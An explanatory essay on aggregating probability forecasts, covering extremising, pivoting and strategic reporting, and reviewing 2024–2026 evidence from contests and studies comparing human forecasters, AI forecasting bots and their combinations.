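*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why a mean of probabilities is often too cautious. One reason is that the scale ends at 0% and 100%, which leaves more room for error on one side. If an event has a 98% chance and two forecasters make opposite errors of 1.5 in log-odds, they report 99.5% and 91.6%. The mean of these is 95.6%, but averaging their log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 98%. Baron and colleagues note that the median also avoids this problem.

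The more important reason is that forecasters may hold different evidence. If an event starts at 50% and two people each find a separate clue that raises the probability to 70%, each clue multiplies the odds by 7/3. Someone who had both clues would reach odds of (7/3)², or a probability of 84%. The mean, median and average of log-odds all give 70%, because none of them adds the effect of the second clue to that of the first. Extremising by a factor of 2, which here means doubling the average log-odds, gives the correct 84%.

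If both people found the same clue, 70% is already right. Extremising it to 84% would worsen the expected Brier score by 0.021.

Most groups are somewhere in between. If calibrated forecasters start from 50% and a share q of their average log-odds comes from evidence they all have, the right factor for n forecasters is

q + n(1 − q).

Evidence that the forecasters share should count once, while their private evidence should be added together. For ten forecasters, this means multiplying the average log-odds by 5.5 if half of it comes from shared evidence, and by 1.9 if nine-tenths does. Bots that read the same articles share nearly all their evidence, so their agreement gives little reason to extremise. Five runs of one model on the same articles give no reason to extremise, although the model may need recalibrating if its forecasts have been too cautious.

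Extremising should also push the combined forecast away from the starting probability, which isn't always 50%. Say an event starts at 20%, and two people with separate clues each say 40%. Together, their clues justify 64%. Doubling the log-odds without allowing for the starting point would lower the forecast from 40% to 31%, even though both clues made the event more likely.

The post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns that the extremizing factor is another number someone has to choose. A factor that worked well for human forecasters with different sources may be far too large for a group of similar bots. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) also considers when the average should move back towards the middle.

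### Correcting for shared information by pivoting

Extremising requires an estimate of how much evidence forecasters share. Palley and Soll's pivoting method gets this information from people's guesses at the others' average forecast. Because the guesses lean more towards public information, the gap between the average forecast and the average guess shows which way the private information points. Pivoting moves the average forecast further in that direction:

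average forecast + k × (average forecast − average guess).

In the earlier example, nine people saw a public forecast of 500,000 car deliveries, and their private signals averaged 460,000. If they all report truthfully, their forecasts average 480,000 and their guesses average 490,000.

| Method | k | Estimate | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0 | 480,000 | 0.278 |
| Minimal pivot | 1 | 470,000 | 0.125 |
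| Best for this example | 1.6 | 464,000 | 0.100 |
| Neutral pivot | 2 | 460,000 | 0.111 |

The best pivot size, k, depends on how precise the signals are and on the size of the group, but Palley and Soll's minimal pivot removes most of the avoidable error without requiring anyone to know that precision. The larger pivot in *Neutral Pivoting* does better here, but it also doubles the effect of any error in the average guess of others' forecasts. If people assume that everyone agrees with them, their guesses equal their own forecasts and pivoting doesn't correct any of the error.

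Palley's *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* reports three experiments, two of them in real-world settings, and finds that the minimal pivot can significantly outperform the simple average. In the coin-flipping experiment in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, the minimal pivot helped most when the coin's chance of heads was near 50% and less when it was near 0% or 100%. Pivoting can also produce probabilities below 0% or above 100%. For example, an average forecast of 95% and an average guess of 85% give 105%, which the organiser would have to cap.

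### How strategic reports spoil the weights

All these methods combine reported probabilities, which in a contest may differ from what the forecasters believe. Extremising can make this problem worse. If two people with separate evidence each believe 70% but report 90% to improve their chance of winning, their average report is already above the 84% that their combined evidence supports, and extremising it by a factor of 2 raises it to 98.8%.

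Weighting forecasters by past accuracy can undervalue someone who exaggerates. A forecaster who reports 90% whenever she believes 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.25 on those questions, the same as someone who always says 50%, so she would get the same weight as someone who knows nothing. A trained combiner could learn that her 90% means 70%, but only while she keeps exaggerating by the same amount. If she takes the lead and starts hedging, her 65% might mean 70%, and the combiner would lower it when it should raise it.

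Copying also distorts the weights. Maya, who believes 60% but reports 81% when the model reports 80%, will have almost the same past score as the model. Weighting by past accuracy therefore treats the two nearly equally, and the model's forecast counts twice. A trained combiner can detect that the two forecasts move together, but it can't recover Maya's 60%.

Lucky bets are harder to detect. In the earlier hidden-coin contest, a bot that always forecasts 67% has a Brier score of about 0.22 if the coin lands heads, compared with 0.25 for the honest forecast of 50%. A combiner trained on that contest alone will then give the bot nearly all the weight, although the same bet is equally likely to fail or succeed in the next contest.

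No published study seems to have measured how much strategic reporting harms learned weights in real contests. Witkowski and colleagues stress that their lottery-based contests let the organiser combine the forecasts however she likes. Such contests would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but she would still have to correct for shared evidence and for bots that make the same mistakes.

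## What contests and studies show about people, models and their combinations

An organiser who combines human and machine forecasts needs to know how accurate each group is and whether either has information the other lacks. Until mid-2025, the best people were clearly more accurate than the best bots. The gap has since almost disappeared on some kinds of questions, and the evidence is mixed on whether combined forecasts are still more accurate than those of the better group alone.

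### Ten Pros against ten bots

In FutureEval, a team of the ten best bots competes against ten Pros whose forecasts it can't see. The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score per question, which is negative when the Pros did better. The figures up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus, and the summer score comes from Wilson.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
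| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

On a yes-no question, a score of −20 means that the bots' probability for the actual outcome was about 82% of the Pros' probability, as when the bots gave 66% and the Pros gave 80%. A score of −0.26 corresponds to 79.8% for the bots and 80% for the Pros.

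The summer result doesn't prove that the teams were equally good. The interval in the last row, estimated from Wilson's p-value of 0.935, is wide enough to include a real advantage of five points for either team. The change since spring is also too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.784). By contrast, Metaculus reported a p-value of 0.00001 for the Pros' lead in Q2 2025.

The bots' big improvement came between Q2 2025 and spring 2026. Metaculus didn't compare them with Pros between those dates, so the scores can't show whether the improvement was gradual or sudden. Better models probably explain only part of it. In Q2 2025, one of Metaculus's own simple bots, running OpenAI's o3, came second among all bots. In spring 2026, o3 still ranked fourth among the 65 simple bots, and its margin of error overlapped with those of the three newer models above it. But only one simple bot made the overall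 top twenty, and none made the top ten. The best operators seem to have overtaken the simple bots by building better systems around the models.

The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several news and web research services in parallel, takes screenshots of the pages that will settle a question, and combines several forecasts. Metaculus attributes this description to the bot's maker and does not say it explains the win.

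Individual Pros lead individual bots by more than the Pro team leads the bot team. On the 99 shared questions in spring, nine of the ten Pros had higher total scores than every bot. The ten Pros averaged 22.6 peer points per question and the ten best-placed bots 17.3, a gap of about 5 points, compared with only 1.25 between the teams. Combining forecasts probably helps the bots more. The Pros can read and discuss one another's forecasts, so they have already shared much of what they know before Metaculus takes their median, whereas the bots work separately and some of their errors cancel when their forecasts are combined.

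In summer 2026, four of the ten Pros still finished ahead of every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places. If just ten of the 274 bots had been as good as the Pros, and everyone's luck had been independent, Pros would have filled the top four places about 4% of the time. But the Pros discuss the questions, so they tend to do well or badly together, which makes the result weaker evidence of superior skill than the 4% suggests.

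In the spring, the bots scored −2.51 on 63 yes-no questions, −5.02 on nine multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on 21 numeric ones. A year earlier, they had lost to the Pros by at least 14 points on each type. Metaculus gives little weight to the differences between types because the samples are small. Over all types, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This would happen if the Pros were usually right to be more confident but lost heavily when they were wrong.

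### The Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench

People took the top two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, and a system from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten. On August 20, a bot called laertes led the summer Cup with 661 points, followed by two people with 621 and 588. AI systems held five of the top ten places at that point, de Neufville reported. The summer Cup ended in September with AI systems in the top two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026), and was the first Cup won by an AI.

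The Cup shows that AI systems can now win an open contest against strong human forecasters, but it is weaker evidence of which group is better. The leader's 40-point margin in August is what a forecaster gains over a rival on a single question by giving the actual outcome 90% throughout while the rival gives it 60%. Simple bots also rank far from the top. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

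ForecastBench has many more questions than the Cup, but its human forecasts are old. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters. For each system, it tested whether its accuracy differed from the superforecasters'. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it, and the lower three would also fit a modest human lead.

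AI systems did best on dataset questions, where they first matched the superforecasters in May 2026. A preliminary leaderboard covers only these questions and gives results within about ten days. By July it ranked 17 submissions above the superforecasters, and the top three came from the company Torchcast. The institute points out that looking up data and working out how often similar things have happened helps with such questions, which suits language models.

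The institute therefore attached more importance to market questions, on which Cassi's system narrowly outranked the superforecasters. The two sides still dispute how much such systems rely on market prices. Good Judgment replies that many market questions are really dataset questions. It cites two of the institute's examples, whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate databases hold most of the information a forecaster needs to answer these questions.

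The more serious weakness is that the human baseline dates from July 2024. Good Judgment describes it as the work of individuals who forecast largely alone and updated little. The superforecasters could discuss more than this suggests, but they couldn't keep revising their forecasts over the following months, as they normally do. The new round that the institute planned for fall 2026 would allow a comparison on current questions, but Good Judgment expects the same problem if the superforecasters again answer only once.

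### Combining bots with bots

Adding more bots to a team can make it much worse. In summer 2026, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did steadily worse until the decline levelled off at about fifty bots.

Metaculus weights every bot in these teams equally, taking the median forecast on yes-no questions and a plain average of the forecast curves on numeric ones. The ten best bots are fewer than 4% of the 274, so the median of the whole field mostly reflects weaker bots. The bots are also far from independent, though they generally don't copy one another's answers. In spring, more than a third of the field were Metaculus's own bots, which differ mainly in the model they run.

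Choosing ten bots by their results on other questions crudely weights them by past accuracy, giving each chosen bot a weight of one-tenth and the rest zero. Metaculus suggests that future teams might do better with strong bots that complement one another. Some operators already try to combine complementary models within a single bot. Jan Flatley-Feldman's nostreambot, which came 11th in spring, takes the median of several leading models and includes Grok because its forecasts are less correlated with the others'.

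Careful weighting can make even two weak models useful. Peng and colleagues tested 1,121 pairs of weaker models, drawn from 70 models in 16 overlapping groups. The models in each group had all answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. They forecast separately, though many had seen the same market prices.

With learned weights, at least one pair matched or beat the group's best model in 11 of the 16 groups, and in all 16 at least one pair came within 5% of it. Someone who had to choose a pair in advance would succeed less often, because the researchers used the test results to identify the winning pair from an average of about 70 per group.

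A more reliable finding is that pairs combined with learned weights were more accurate than both of their members 96% of the time, compared with 66% for pairs combined with a simple mean. The weights didn't have to add up to 100%, so they could lower every forecast and correct a general lean towards Yes. In a control experiment, correcting each model separately couldn't generally explain the gains.

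The method worked especially well on finance questions, but the best single models had Brier scores of 0.210 to 0.247 on them, not much better than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50%. There was less room to improve on political questions, where the best models scored 0.075 to 0.111.

### When a less accurate forecaster helps

Two numbers determine whether adding a less accurate forecaster would have improved a stronger one's Brier score. Let G be the gap between their Brier scores and D the average squared difference between their forecasts. The weighting formula from the previous section then simplifies, and the best weight on the less accurate forecaster is

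½ × (1 − G/D).

The weaker forecaster helps only if D is larger than G. If D equals G, the stronger forecaster has already taken account of everything useful in the weaker one's forecasts, and moving towards them only adds error. A simple average beats the stronger forecaster only if D is more than twice G.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI system built for the investment firm Bridgewater on 322 prediction markets about politics, economics and technology, with forecasts at five dates in each. The market prices were more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.1106 compared with 0.1258 for the AI system, but a combination of the two was more accurate than either.

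The gap of 0.0152 implies a minimum difference between the forecasts. The table shows what the combination could achieve, using the square root of D as the typical difference and allowing no negative weights.

| Typical difference | Best weight on AI system | Brier score with best weight | Brier score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0% | 0.1106 | 0.1157 |
| 15 points | 16% | 0.1100 | 0.1126 |
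| 20 points | 31% | 0.1068 | 0.1082 |
| 25 points | 38% | 0.1017 | 0.1026 |

Combining the AI system's forecasts with the market's could improve on the market only if the two typically differed by more than about 12 percentage points. If they differed by 15 points, the best weighting would have given a small gain, but an organiser who took the simple average would have concluded that the AI system was useless.

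Alur and colleagues also let the model do the combining, by showing it the market price before it forecast. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the results were:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without search or price | 0.116 |
| Model without search, shown the price | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| Model with search, not shown the price | 0.085 |
| Model with search, shown the price | 0.075 |

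These forecasts are no longer independent, and the model itself determines how much weight the market price gets. Its forecasts were less accurate than the price when it could not search. Search gave it information to add, and its forecasts became considerably more accurate than the price. The researchers blocked the largest prediction-market sites in this experiment to prevent undetected copying.

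Both tests used past events, so the model might have found articles written after the forecast date. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results revealed later information. The sample of 76 questions is also small. On those questions, the superforecasters' median scored 0.074, about as good as the system's best result.

### The venture tournament

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* found no benefit from combining people and models. Models and people ranked 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much they would raise. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. The people were 346 managers recruited online and three investors with MBAs, who worked under supervision without technology.

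The ranking from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the true ranking. The best investor reached 0.45, and the managers as a group reached 0.19. Combining the best investor's ranking with the best model's gave 0.67. The researchers combined rankings using several standard voting and averaging rules, none of which learned weights from past results.

Replacing equal weights with better ones would hardly have helped. If the combination was roughly an average of the two rankings, the three correlations imply that the investor's ranking had a correlation of about 0.58 with the model's. The best possible weights would then leave the result at about 0.74 and give the investor's ranking almost no weight. The investor's judgement apparently added very little to the model's. Both had read the same project descriptions, so the investor had no private information to contribute.

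The evidence is thin because it comes from only 30 projects and the best of three investors. The difference between that investor and the best model was not quite significant (p = 0.063). Combining Gemini with GPT-5 Mini, which scored 0.71 alone, gave 0.77, but that gain could also easily be luck.

The managers did much better when judged by their top picks. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much money as the five most successful ones, compared with 50% for the best investor's choices. They were poor at ordering mediocre projects but good at spotting the few big successes. An organiser who wanted to pick investments might therefore give them more weight than their correlation of 0.19 suggests.

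### Why other studies found gains

The early studies that found gains tested much weaker models. In a 2024 experiment known as *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, the median of twelve models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people on 31 questions, as Douven recounts. Showing models the human median then improved their accuracy by 17% to 28%, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In that second test, the models weren't independent of the crowd, and the models determined how far their forecasts moved. The result shows that a weak forecaster gains from seeing a better forecast, but not that the weak forecast can improve the better one.

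The same paper describes a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts that does compare mixed groups with groups of only people and groups of only models. In groups of 2 to 16 members, the mixed groups were more accurate than either. The models were individually more accurate than the people, but the people's answers varied more. These conditions favour combining them, because people whose errors differ from the models' can cancel some of the models' errors even if the people are less accurate.

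Whether the added forecaster had new information explains much of the disagreement between studies. Bridgewater's system could find news that the market had underused. The Kickstarter investor used the same page as a stronger model. In the full field of FutureEval bots, most bots added correlated errors and little new information. The choice of weights explains some of the remaining disagreement, because a simple average fails in cases where giving the added forecaster less weight would have helped.

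Learned weights aren't always better, though. Economists have long known that simple averages of expert forecasts often beat more complicated combinations, partly because there are too few past forecasts to estimate good weights. In *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?*, Ren and Wang (2025) gave the language model Qwen three quarters of forecasts from experts surveyed by the European Central Bank, along with the true values, and asked it for a combined forecast of growth, inflation or unemployment.

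Here people supply the forecasts and a model estimates how far to trust each one. This is difficult to test on old data because figures such as euro-area inflation appear all over the web, and a model may reproduce the answer from its training data instead of weighing the experts well.

### People who forecast with AI help

A person can also combine her judgement with a model's before submitting a single forecast. In the best-known trial of this, *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues let 991 people consult an AI assistant while they forecast. One group's assistant was instructed to reason like a superforecaster, and another's to be overconfident and neglect how often similar events happen. A control group had an older model that gave no forecasts.

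Both assistants, one good and one deliberately flawed, made people 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. Excluding one unusual question that strongly affected the results, the gains were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the flawed one. Surprisingly, even the flawed assistant helped a lot, perhaps because people ignored its bad advice or thought harder when they had something to argue with.

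Newer experiments are less encouraging. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* cites a 2026 study by Kanis and colleagues in which using a language model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about strategic decisions but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate, especially when time was short. It also cites Camuffo and colleagues (2026), who found that the assistant's design affected whether people examined its suggestions critically or just accepted them.

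The 2024 trial compared people who had good assistants with people who had a poor one, which was the natural comparison when models were weaker than good forecasters. Now that the best systems are close to the best people, it is more important to know whether an assisted person forecasts better than the model alone, and the trial wasn't designed to test that.

### Do people still add accuracy?

Good Judgment argues that the best forecasts come from people with AI help. It uses AI for tasks from writing questions to drafting reports, but always keeps people involved in its work for clients. It says language models haven't equalled its superforecasters in that work, though it admits the sample is small.

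Good Judgment also points to cases where superforecasters resisted a market's overreaction. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung towards expecting the US central bank to stop raising interest rates. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment argues that an AI system anchored to market prices would have followed the market.

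These examples show that skilled people can beat a market, but not that people improve on a current AI system. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, chose the examples itself. Its strongest evidence comes from randomised trials in the Good Judgment Project, in which teams of people beat individuals. That is a reason to let people work together, but not to prefer them to models. Good Judgment also cites Metaculus's finding that Pros had led the bots in every comparison "by a large margin". That described mid-2025 well, but the Pros' leads in the two 2026 seasons were 1.25 and 0.26 points.

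People on the other side rely mostly on how fast models have improved. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, he thought they were close and that the remaining question was how much human supervision AI forecasters need. Astral Codex Ten said people and AI systems were in a "statistical dead heat" and reported that a few top superforecasters were no longer confident of beating the bots.

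De Neufville, who works with Preseen, says an AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's election board. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville used to think human judgement was essential, but now suspects that people often use judgement because a full analysis would take too long.

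He also writes that AI systems can't open some web pages that people can read, sometimes misapply probability or trust their own reasoning too much, and miss connections that other forecasters would make. A person who checked for such mistakes could improve a forecast without being a better forecaster overall than the AI. But she would need to recognise the mistakes reliably, because every unnecessary correction makes the forecast worse.

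FutureEval gives a rough idea of how much people add on short-term questions. Judging by the published margin of error, the probabilities that the Pro and bot teams gave to the actual outcome in spring 2026 typically differed by a factor of about 1.2, such as 60% against 50%. This implies that the average of the two teams' forecasts would have scored within about one point of the Pros' own. Averaging could have raised the bots' score slightly but done little for the Pros'. Extremising the average might have achieved more, but only if the two teams had relied on different evidence.

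People may add more on questions about new geopolitical situations and risks with little data, which Good Judgment says its clients ask. FutureEval's questions resolve within months, and half of ForecastBench's come from statistics, so neither is a good test of that claim. On ordinary questions, people need far more time per question than bots do, which is hard to justify for a gain of a point or two unless a lot depends on the answer.
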